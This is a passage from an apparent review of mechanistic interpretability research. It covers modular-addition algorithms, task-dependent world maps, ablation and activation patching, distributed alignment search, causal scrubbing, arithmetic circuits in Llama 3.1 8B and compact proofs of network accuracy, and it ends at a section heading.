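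They applied PCA to the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two components accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group of units with the same frequency, and both plots showed the same disc. They also trained 703 networks of each architecture and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each hidden unit most. In both types of transformer, that pair usually had a close to b, as expected if the starting angles are equal. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

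That conclusion seems too strong. When they recalculated gradient symmetry using every combination of a, b and c, it still separated the two types of transformer clearly, with a distance of 0.775 between their distributions (0 means identical). Distance irrelevance separated them much less, at 0.21. Neither measurement could classify every network. Some hidden units in the ordinary transformers also received a wave in a+b, which the researchers interpret as attention doing a weak form of multiplication.

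Nanda and colleagues' results are also hard to explain with the disc alone. In their transformer, the waves for a+b accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the ten sums that determine the scores. If those sums had the Pizza's extra factor, the figure would be about 81%. Their transformer therefore probably did some real multiplication, unless the hidden units removed the factor in another way. The two algorithms may be the ends of a range, with most trained transformers somewhere between them.

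One of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' architectures, which received the vectors for a and b side by side instead of added together, clearly didn't use the disc. Four components of roughly equal size accounted for the variation in its units' inputs, as expected if the starting angles were independent, and its units responded about equally strongly to all pairs. Wang and colleagues prove that this arrangement can work with units that only set negative sums to zero. If each unit's output wave has a starting angle equal to the sum of its two input angles, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the network gets wider. When the two input angles are equal, their sum is the doubled angle that He and colleagues found.

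All these accounts rely on each unit settling on one frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that training doesn't always produce this, at least in a network with one hidden unit. Training on the task therefore doesn't guarantee the waves, but we can't learn much about the disputed networks from one that is so much smaller.

### Seven tasks on one map

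In the geometry study, both the GNN and the transformer arranged the positions in a grid. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) tested how much an arrangement like this depends on the task by training transformers on questions about the locations of 5,075 real cities. The transformers never received the coordinates. Each city had a random number as its name, and each training example was a short line of text containing a question, such as the distance between cities 865 and 4879, and its answer.

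In five of the seven tasks, the network had to give the distance between two cities, the compass direction from one to another, the angle formed by three, the area of a triangle, or the perimeter of a polygon. In the other two, it had to judge whether a city was inside the shape formed by others, or whether two line segments between cities crossed. Park treated the map as flat, so every answer followed from plane geometry.

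Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently. Under PCA, the distance task produced thread-like shapes, the angle task a two-dimensional sheet and the compass task separate clusters, while judging whether a city was inside a shape produced a diffuse cloud. Linear probes could still recover the cities' coordinates from most of these networks, some more cleanly than others. A probe picks out only the directions that carry the coordinates. When Park rotated the plots to show other directions, the networks looked much less alike.

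To compare the arrangements, Park used centered kernel alignment (CKA). Individual activations can't be compared directly, because one network might store longitude in its first number and another might spread it over fifty. CKA instead compares how similar each network makes each pair of cities. It works in three steps:

1. For each network, subtract the average city vector from every city's vector.
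2. Take the dot product of every pair of city vectors. This gives a table K for one network and a table L for the other.
3. Multiply the matching entries of K and L, add up the products, and divide by √(sum of K² × sum of L²).

The result is between 0 and 1, and rotating all of a network's vectors or scaling them by the same amount doesn't change it. It can be fairly high even for different shapes. Three evenly spaced cities on a straight line and three at the corners of an equilateral triangle have a CKA of 0.71.

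For networks trained on one task, CKA varied considerably, even between seeds on the same task. The distance networks were especially unlike the others. CKA rose when Park trained networks on two or three tasks, averaging about 0.85 in the later layers. This average includes only pairs of networks with no task in common, so the similarity wasn't just a result of training on the same task.

Park connects this to the "multitask scaling hypothesis", which holds that fewer internal arrangements work for many tasks than for one. The result supports the hypothesis, but networks trained on more tasks also had more distinct examples. Every network processed 42 million lines in total, but each task had only one million distinct lines, so a single-task network repeated its examples twice as often as a two-task network did. Some of the convergence could come from that difference.

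All of Park's networks also had the same architecture. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares transformers with recurrent networks on a simpler task, predicting the next step of a random walk that must end at a certain place. The walks had different rules, such as two possible endpoints or obstacles to avoid. Immediately after the attention layer, transformers trained on different rules had almost the same map of position and elapsed time, with a CKA of 0.95 to 0.97. Their later layers were much less similar, because they adapted the map to each rule. The recurrent networks predicted equally well but had no separate stage with such a map. So networks that do the same task equally well may still organise their computation differently.

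A network trained only on Park's line-crossing task never learned it, and probes couldn't recover the coordinates from the network. When Park paired line crossing with any one of the other tasks, the network learned both. Park speculates that the network learns where the cities are from the other task and can then use those locations for line crossing. This matters when comparing networks, because a network's method for one task may depend on the other tasks it was trained on.

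### A map without a procedure

A network trained on all seven tasks arranged cities so regularly that PCA alone showed a recognisable world map. Park then tested whether the network could add new places to this map. He invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and trained the network further on questions about them from one task at a time, mixed with a small amount of the original data.

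If every task used the same map, a network that learned where the new Atlantis cities are through one task should be able to use them in all the others. This transfer worked well from the angle task. When trained on the distance task, the network learned to give distances for Atlantis but didn't improve on the other six tasks. Combining distance questions with another task's questions often gave worse results than training on the better of the two sets alone.

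Park also trained a probe on 4,000 real cities and used it to locate the Atlantis cities. The errors were almost ten times larger when the extra training had included distances. A network trained with these cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so the location of Atlantis didn't cause the errors. Park suggests that training on distances stored the new cities in directions that the other tasks don't use. The evidence is a correlation, and the study doesn't identify the mechanism.

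These experiments recover a map but not the procedure that uses it. To find a distance, a network might subtract the coordinates, square the differences, add them and take the square root. Or it might divide the map into regions and combine remembered distances between them. Both methods could use the same city vectors, so a probe or a CKA score can't show which one the network uses. The Atlantis results also leave it unclear whether the network relies on the map that the probe finds when it does the distance task.

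### Comparing procedures without naming them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to compare the algorithms themselves. They call a description of an algorithm at a chosen level of detail an interpretation, and define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all of those networks, so they estimate equivalence with a score called congruity.

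To compare networks X and Y, a researcher makes altered copies of X by changing only parts outside the circuit responsible for the task. These copies should still use X's algorithm. The researcher then checks whether a copy's activations are more similar to those of another version of X or to those of Y. Two sets of activations are similar to the extent that a linear formula can convert one into the other. The researcher does the same with copies of Y. If X and Y share an algorithm, the two outcomes of each comparison should be equally likely, and the resulting score, called congruity, is close to 1. If the copies are always more similar to versions of their own network, the score is 0.

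Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same procedure had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The score therefore reflects how closely two procedures are related, which makes it harder to say what value counts as "the same algorithm".

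They also tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different circuit in the Pythia family. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. It was high even between Pythia models of very different sizes, so researchers might be able to analyse a small model and apply the result to a large one.

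That would be useful, but the evidence is limited. Models in the same family have similar designs and training data, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to this task. Two of the smaller Pythia models also had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can't fully explain why. The method also still requires some interpretation, since Sun and Toneva used the circuits from the earlier studies to decide which parts they could safely alter.

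In a third experiment, they compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next word or symbol in ordinary text and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all next-word predictions. It was clearly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar. For articles and prepositions, it was about the same as the overall average. This fits the idea that GPT-2 uses some of the same grammatical processing for both tasks, but it doesn't identify the shared steps.

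Sun and Toneva also prove upper and lower bounds on how different two interpretations can be, given how different the networks' activations are. The upper bound loosens as the interpretations become more abstract, because networks with very different activations can then count as implementing the same interpretation. McCracken and colleagues' general algorithm for modular addition is abstract enough that a network that averages points and one that multiplies sines and cosines could both implement it and still have low congruity.

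## Changing internal states to test a proposed algorithm

A probe can read B−A from the geometry network's activations, but to find out whether the network uses that step, a researcher has to change the activations while the network is running. The crudest tests only damage the network. In stricter tests, a researcher replaces one meaningful value with another and checks whether the network's new answer is exactly the one the proposed algorithm predicts.

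### Ablation

Researchers ablate part of a network by overwriting that part's activations with uninformative values, then measure how much worse the output gets. When Nanda and colleagues removed ten weighted sums from their modular addition transformer, it did worse than guessing. A drop like this suggests that the network needs something from the missing part, but doesn't show what. If the output doesn't get worse, the network may not need the part, or another part may have taken over. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions backup components in language models that become active only when the usual ones are missing.

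The result also depends on what replaces the activations. The hand-built triangle network adds up three edge tests, each worth 0 or 1, and accepts a point if the total is above 2.5. Suppose a researcher overwrites the test for the sloping edge:

- With 0, the total can never exceed 2, so the network rejects every point.
- With 1, the network goes wrong only for points beyond the sloping edge.
- With the test's average value, the result depends on the sample. If 60% of the sampled points pass the test, a point inside the triangle gets 2.6 and the network accepts it. If 40% pass, it gets 2.4 and the network rejects everything.

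The same problem affects faithfulness scores for circuits. Researchers usually calculate these by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much the output changes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define such an ablation, including the size of the parts ablated, the replacement value (zero, an average, noise or activations from another input), and whether to change every token position or only some. No two of the published studies it compares make all the same choices, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

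Researchers can reduce the problem by fixing the choices in advance and reporting several versions of the score. They can also replace a part's activations with those from other real inputs, which keeps the part within its normal range. But the score then depends on which inputs they pick. A circuit that does well under one kind of ablation may also do badly under another.

### Activation patching

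Activation patching replaces a component's activations on one input with its activations on another. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher saves one component's activations during that run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the component's activations with the saved ones. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component carries information that helps determine the city.

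A change from "Rome" to "Paris" is more specific evidence than ablation gives, since damage alone would rarely produce that answer. But it doesn't show which information the component carries. It could be the city's name, the country or the landmark's identity, because the patch moves all of them together. If the answer stays "Rome", the component may be irrelevant, or several components may each supply part of the information, so that changing one isn't enough.

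### An interchange test for translations

An interchange intervention, like the earlier swap of the sum A+C, is a patch whose result the proposed algorithm predicts. In Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if such swaps have the same effect in both.

The translation rule D = C + (B−A) gives a simple example of how such a test could work, though Mojžíšek and colleagues report no such test. The base puzzle has A at [5, 2], B at [2, 2] and C at [4, 3], which puts D at [1, 3]. A donor puzzle has A at [3, 6], B at [5, 7] and C at [10, 10], so its step B−A is (2, 1) and D is at [12, 11].

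The researcher runs the donor puzzle, saves the activations thought to hold the step, and swaps them into a run of the base puzzle. If the network stores the step separately and adds it to C, D should move to [4, 3] + (2, 1) = [6, 4].

If D instead stays at [1, 3], the network doesn't use the swapped activations, at least not on their own. If D moves to [12, 11], the swap probably transferred the donor's whole answer. If D moves to an unrelated point, the swap may have transferred only part of the step or disturbed something else.

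Each way of ordering the arithmetic predicts a different swap:

| What the network computes first | Value from the donor puzzle | Predicted position of D |
|---|---|---|
| B−A, then adds C | (2, 1) | [6, 4] |
| C−A, then adds B | (7, 4) | [9, 6] |
| B+C, then subtracts A | (15, 17) | [10, 15] |

Where the researcher makes the swap matters as much as the value swapped in. Suppose the researcher makes it in the network's input, where the vectors for A, B and C are still separate and simply hold coordinates. Changing B−A to (2, 1) without changing A+B or C moves A to (2.5, 1.5) and B to (4.5, 2.5). D then moves to [6, 4] whichever formula the network uses, because the three formulas always give the same result. To distinguish them, the researcher must find a later stage where swapping B−A moves D as predicted but swapping C−A or B+C does not.

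A single swap might also have little lasting effect, because the geometry network recomputes the translation's constraint vector in every round from the vectors of the four points. If the network moves D halfway to its target in each round, a swap in the last round would move D only to about (3.5, 3.5). The researcher would have to repeat the swap over several rounds, and perhaps change the LSTM memory too. Otherwise, the test could fail even if the network does use the step.

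Passing the test would show that the network uses the step, but not that it adds the step to a position. A network that looks up where each step leads from each position would also put D at [6, 4].

### Scoring the swaps

One successful swap could be luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) calls the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction the interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers usually estimate it from a random sample of pairs. There can be too many pairs to test them all. The 28.5 million possible translations on the grid would give about 800 trillion pairs.

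The choice of puzzle pairs affects the score. If both puzzles in a pair have the same step, the swap should change nothing, so a network unaffected by the swap will pass. This matters most in tasks with few possible answers, where many swaps leave the answer unchanged. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) therefore reports success rates only for swaps that change the output.

A network can answer every input correctly and still disagree with the proposed algorithm on some swaps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with two true-or-false inputs, where the network was right on all four combinations. The proposed algorithm had two intermediate variables, and there were 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. The network's output differed from the algorithm's on six of them, so its accuracy on swaps was 81.25%. One training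 update based on the result of a swap raised this to 100% without changing the network's ordinary answers.

### Searching for the right direction

To run an interchange test, a researcher must propose where the network stores a quantity, which may be spread across several units. Suppose the network stores a value as the sum of two units' activations and uses their difference for something else. The activations are (4, 2) in the base run and (9, 3) in the donor run. Copying the donor's first activation into the base run would change both the sum and the difference. To change only the sum, the researcher has to set the activations to (7, 5), which gives the donor's sum of 12 and keeps the base run's difference of 2.

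Distributed alignment search finds such combinations automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of directions, k. The search starts with k directions at right angles to each other, swaps the activations along them, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction. It then adjusts the directions to reduce the error, using the same kind of training that sets a network's weights, but the network's own weights stay fixed. If the columns of a matrix R are the directions, the new activation is

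h = h_base + R(Rᵀh_donor − Rᵀh_base)

The part in brackets is the difference between the two runs along the chosen directions. Any component at right angles to those directions keeps its value from the base run.

The researcher then measures the accuracy on pairs that the search hasn't used. A high score means that those directions behave like the proposed quantity on new inputs of the same kind. A low score is harder to interpret, because the network may not use the quantity, or the search may have covered the wrong layer, used too few directions or failed to find the right ones. The search can also overfit, which Makelov and colleagues found was a real concern when it used sentences with only a few names.

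### Pathways the network doesn't normally use

The search selects any direction that changes the output, so it can find one that works for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is two times the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is always 0.

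Suppose x is 1 in the base run, giving activations (1, 0, 1), and 5 in the donor run, giving (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction that combines the first two units equally also changes the output to 5. This swap changes the sum of the first two units from 1 to 5 and leaves their difference at 1, so the new activations are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2×2 + 1 = 5. The swap transfers information from the first unit to the second, which affects the output, but no information passes between these units in an ordinary run.

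Researchers saw a similar result in GPT-2 Small, on sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, where the model has to give the other name. They looked for a single direction that represents the order of the names. They searched the hidden units in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. They also searched the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

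They measured how much each patch reduced the gap between the model's scores for the two names. If the reduction exceeds 100%, the model on average gives the wrong name a higher score, as it should after the swap.

| What they patched | Reduction in the gap | Share of answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the hidden units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
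| All the hidden units | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, keeping only the part read by the main heads for the task | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the hidden units has its effect mainly through a component that normally has no effect. Such components are easy to find because the layer compresses 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the independent directions don't affect its output. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

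Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check also rejects genuine directions. Makelov and colleagues consider the third unit genuine in the network that copies x. But part of that unit's direction also has no effect on the output, because changes in the second and third units can cancel out. When Wu and colleagues removed that part, the swap changed the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. They also argue that the search in GPT-2 failed to find any relevant structure, because at most 4.2% of the answers changed. They routinely see much higher accuracies in their own work, such as about 85% for a reasoning task in another language model.

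The objection to the check is convincing, but the argument about low accuracy is weaker. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components can contribute to one answer, so three that each halve the gap could together reverse it. They also found patches that did change a larger model's answers about facts, such as the location of a landmark. These patches stopped working when they removed the part that can't affect the output. Patching all of the layer's hidden units had a negligible effect.

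That last comparison is probably the most useful safeguard. If a layer normally carries some information, replacing all of the layer's activations should transfer that information too. In the network that copies x, patching the first two units together leaves the output at 1, which correctly shows that they don't carry x to the output. This test depends on treating those two units as one component, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the division is artificial in such a small network. Layers and attention heads are less arbitrary divisions.

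Patching a whole component is less precise because it moves everything in the component, so the two inputs must differ only in the quantity under test. Makelov and colleagues also consider the residual stream safer to patch, because all earlier components at a token position have to act through it. But finding a quantity there shows only when it is available, not which component computed it.

### Mappings that can match almost anything

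Distributed alignment search uses linear mappings, which can rotate the space of activations but can't bend it. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require mappings to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without some restriction on the mappings, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to any network that solves it, given a few assumptions. The main ones are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input exactly, that each layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network's layers can accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.

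Roughly, because the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can itself determine both inputs in a swap, compute the algorithm's answer, and set the activations so that the network outputs it. In the geometry network, such a mapping could make D = C + (B−A) pass the test even if the network used a lookup table.

The proof shows that a mapping exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained such mappings and tested them on unseen pairs. With the most complex mapping, a small network with random weights reached more than 80% interchange accuracy on a task about whether vectors are equal. Untrained language models reached 100% on a task that involved naming the right person, even though they couldn't do the task themselves. For a model with 410 million parameters, the most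 complex mapping gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only once training had finished.

Restricting the search to linear mappings therefore makes the test meaningful again, but the search may then miss quantities that a network stores in a curved form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, but says that nobody had found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. The risk may be greater for the geometry network because its position vectors lie on a curved sheet. A linear search could fail to find the step even if the network used it.

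An untrained network of the same design is a useful control. If the same search scores as well on it, the result comes mostly from the mapping. A researcher who needs non-linear mappings could report scores for increasingly complex ones in both the trained and untrained networks. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to set a limit on that complexity.

### Causal scrubbing

Interchange tests usually check one quantity at a time and can miss other information that the network uses. Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a whole explanation at once, including its claims about what doesn't matter. The researcher replaces every activation that should be replaceable if the explanation is correct, then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

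Suppose the explanation is that D depends only on the step B−A and the position of C. In the base puzzle, the step is (−3, 0) and C is at [4, 3]. The researcher makes three kinds of replacement:

1. The activations that supposedly hold the step come from a random puzzle with the same step, such as one with A at [9, 4] and B at [6, 4].
2. The activations that supposedly hold C come from another puzzle with C at [4, 3].
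3. All other activations come from any puzzle at all.

If the explanation is right, D stays at [1, 3]. If the network also uses the absolute position of A, or information from a part that is irrelevant under the explanation, its answers should get worse. For an algorithm with several steps, the researcher works backward from the output and chooses replacements for each step in the same way.

A failed scrub shows that the explanation leaves something out or puts something in the wrong place, but it doesn't show which. A pass is stronger evidence when the explanation is more specific. If an explanation treats every detail of the input as important, nothing can be replaced, so the network keeps its full performance. The method also tests which inputs the network treats alike, but not what it does with them. An explanation in terms of A−B would pass whenever one in terms of B−A does, because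 two puzzles with the same B−A also have the same A−B. The score is usually an average, so errors in opposite directions can partly cancel. Interchange swaps are therefore still useful after a successful scrub, because they require the answer to change in a predicted way.

### An addition module in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) used several of these tests to study how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The researchers concluded that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. Earlier work had shown that the model represents months in a circle, so it might instead have found the answer by moving six places round the circle.

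They first used distributed alignment search on months, weekdays, hours and plain addition, with 3,584 pairs of prompts for the search and 512 for testing. They used only prompts that the model answered correctly, and at most 16 of 4,096 directions. At the last token, just before the ordinary units of layer 18, they could swap the starting month with 93.4% accuracy and the number of months to add with 97.5% accuracy. Just after those units, accuracy for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but they could now swap the answer with 85.2% accuracy. This suggests that the units in layer 18 combine the two inputs.

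The pattern was similar for weekdays and hours. In plain addition, the researchers could swap the answer with 96.6% accuracy but the two inputs with only 61.7% and 63.8%. They suggest the model may already have partly combined the two numbers before the swap.

Patching between tasks gave the most direct evidence that the model uses ordinary addition. When the researchers moved the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Across the three calendar and clock tasks, this worked at least 40% of the time. They also moved the result of a month question into an addition prompt. More than 60% of the time, the model gave either the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, such as 14 or 114 for six months after August. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit in month questions because the sums are always small.

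A method that only moved around a circle of 12 months could not produce these results. The sums 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but after the patch the model gave different numbers for them. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, the patch revealed the correct sum (30 for twenty months after October, for example) 63% of the time.

The model seems to represent the sum on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The number 14 is four tenths of the way round the circle with period 10 and four fifths of the way round the circle with period 5. Circles with long and short periods complement each other, as different frequencies do in modular addition. These periods suit decimal numbers rather than a 12-month year.

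Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find these circles in plain addition, then used the probes to change the model's answers on the other tasks. For "What is four months after March?", the sum is 3 + 4 = 7. They calculated where 6 would be on each circle and moved the activations there, which should change the answer from July to June. They changed five circles at once for months and three for weekdays. On average, the model gave the intended answers.

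However, the researchers made each circle ten times its natural size. They say that needing such a strong change suggests the circles alone may not fully override the model's later computation. The results also depended on the prompt, with the method working for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failing on "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article by the company where several of the researchers work, presents this experiment as proof that the model computes with the circles, although a footnote calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" because of the amplification.

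The patches between tasks don't have this weakness, since they used activations at their normal size. They support the claim that the model computes a sum and uses it. There is less evidence that these particular circles carry the sum at their normal size.

The researchers also identified 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of the units there, that write strongly to the directions for the sum. They chose the cut-off by eye. In separate tests, they set these units to zero, reversed their signs, and set all the other units in the layer to zero. The table shows the model's accuracy, with additions of up to one full cycle for the calendar and clock tasks.

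| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 units kept in layer 18 | The 28 units set to zero | The 28 units' signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |
| Plain addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |

Most of the layer's contribution to these tasks comes from the 28 units. The table also shows that the type of ablation matters. The model still answers half of the hour questions correctly when the units are set to zero, but only a sixth when their signs are reversed. Setting the units to zero only removes their contribution, while reversing their signs makes them point to the wrong place on the circles.

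The units fall into groups, one for each period. In one experiment, the researchers set to zero only the two units for odd and even sums. The model then gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity, as expected if those units distinguish odd from even.

The units also offer a simple way to multiply sines and cosines, which networks need to do to add angles. Each unit in this part of Llama calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a smooth function and multiplies the result by the other. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 units use one sum mainly for the starting time and the other mainly for the number of hours to add.

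The evidence for weekdays is less consistent. To make the patches fit, the researchers had to assume that the model counts Monday as 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They chose both numberings after seeing the results, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The ablations still show that the model needs the same 28 units for weekdays.

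Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions about moving forward in time. They did not investigate how the model turns a sum such as 14 into February, and most of its mistakes seem to arise in that step. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of those where the sum went past 12.

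## Proving that an extracted procedure matches the network

Ablations and interchange tests usually cover only a sample of inputs, so a network may still behave differently from the extracted procedure on an input nobody tried. For some small networks, researchers can prove a statement about every input.

The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input and measure its exact accuracy. Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 input pairs, so a computer can do this almost instantly. There are far too many geometry puzzles for this. Mojžíšek and colleagues' upper estimate is 10^26 puzzles, which would take about three trillion years to run at a million per second. Even then, one run per puzzle wouldn't be enough, because the random starting vectors can affect the answer.

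### Compact proofs

Running every input through a network requires no understanding of how it works, but a researcher who has that understanding should be able to skip most of the inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to grade explanations. The researchers use an explanation to write a program, called a verifier, that computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights. A mathematical proof guarantees that the bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can only make the bound lower.

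A verifier that always returns 0% as its lower bound on accuracy is valid but useless, and researchers call such a bound vacuous. A verifier that runs the network on every input returns the exact accuracy but takes the longest. The goal is to prove a high bound with little computation.

Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Each transformer receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are only about 16.8 million possible sequences, so the researchers could run them all and find the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

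These transformers have a single attention head and no hidden units. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.44. In the sequence 10, 12, 7, 11, the number 12 gets about 73% of the attention, 11 gets 21%, 10 gets 6% and 7 almost none, so 12 has the highest score. Because 3.44 is more than 3, the largest number gets more attention than three copies of the number just below it combined. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

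The first shortcut works because attention produces a weighted average. If a mixture of 10s and 7s could beat the 12, then 10s alone or 7s alone could beat it too. The verifier therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Faster verifiers avoid going through every combination of three numbers by using more of the explanation, such as the finding that the attention a number gets hardly depends on the last number in the sequence.

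| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Avoid checking every combination of three | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without a correction for shared variation | 34.9% | 2 million |

The faster proofs lose accuracy because they have to assume the worst about anything they don't calculate. Suppose one part of a network adds 5 to the right answer's score when the last number is even and subtracts 5 when it is odd, while another part does the reverse, so the two cancel. A proof that examines each part separately has to allow for both subtracting 5 at once, a loss of 10. The correction in the table reduces this error by moving variation that two parts share into one of them, and it doubles the guaranteed accuracy. Gross and colleagues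 liken their proofs to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to the most harmful values possible, instead of zeros or averages.

The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. Proofs that used more understanding of the network tended to be shorter. Among proofs of the same length, those for networks that fitted the explanation better tended to guarantee higher accuracy. This is some evidence that the bounds measure the quality of an explanation, although it comes from one very simple task.

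The main obstacle is the small remainders that no explanation covers. The table of attention scores is the product of four tables of weights. Nearly all of the product follows a single pattern, in which attention rises with the size of the number, so replacing the product with that pattern causes only a small error. To save more time, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of the four tables before multiplying them, but then had to assume that the four errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

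Small errors often cancel. A hundred random errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless it can show why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that the cancellation often has no short explanation, and they suggest that future work might settle for estimating the typical case. The problem would probably be severe for the geometry network, because its errors could build up over 15 or more rounds.

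### A formula for the hidden layer in modular addition

Hidden units make proofs harder because they respond differently depending on whether their input is positive or negative. Nanda and colleagues, and later Zhong and colleagues, described the hidden layer's input and output in a modular addition network, but they confirmed the output by running the network on every pair of inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for how the layer works in transformers that use the Pizza algorithm with a modulus of 59.

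The layer has to turn half the summed angle into the whole summed angle. Yip and colleagues found the pattern that He and colleagues later reported in their own network. Each unit carries mainly one frequency, its output wave has twice the starting angle of its input wave, φ, and the starting angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the units therefore approximates an integral, the area under a curve:

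∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

ReLU means setting negative values to zero, and φ goes once around the circle. The right-hand side is the score for an answer c. Each unit contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. The unit's starting angle determines where on the curve the rectangle takes its height, and the size of the unit's weights determines the rectangle's width.

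A few rectangles can be enough. For 9 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, eight units with starting angles 45 degrees apart give the right answer, 2, a score of 0.62, compared with an exact area of 0.67. The neighbouring answers 1 and 3 get 0.53 and 0.56. (The Pizza algorithm multiplies all these scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order.)

The formula leads to a quick proof. The slope of the relevant curve never exceeds 2, so it stays close to the top of each narrow rectangle. Yip and colleagues could therefore put an upper limit on the error for every possible input using only the rectangles' positions and widths, without running the network.

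For the four main frequencies in one network, the researchers proved that the error was at most 48% to 70% of the size of the exact result. The real error was 3% to 5%. They don't know an efficient way to account for errors in neighbouring regions that partly cancel. A naive bound is 85%, so the 70% bound is only a modest improvement. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, every unit had the same main frequency in its input and output. Within those 100, the real errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies, and the median bound for these was 40%, lower than the bounds for the first network.

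Yip and colleagues also explained why the Clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in this network's scores and the Pizza formula for only 86%, even though the network's attention was constant and couldn't do the Clock's multiplication. They traced this to a weaker wave that most units carry at double their main frequency. This wave helps the right answer most where the Pizza's scores are weakest, so the doubled frequencies seem to be useful, whereas Zhong and colleagues had suspected they were leftovers from early training. Scores that fit the Clock formula are therefore weaker evidence that attention multiplies the inputs, including in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

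### Three explanations of networks that combine rearrangements

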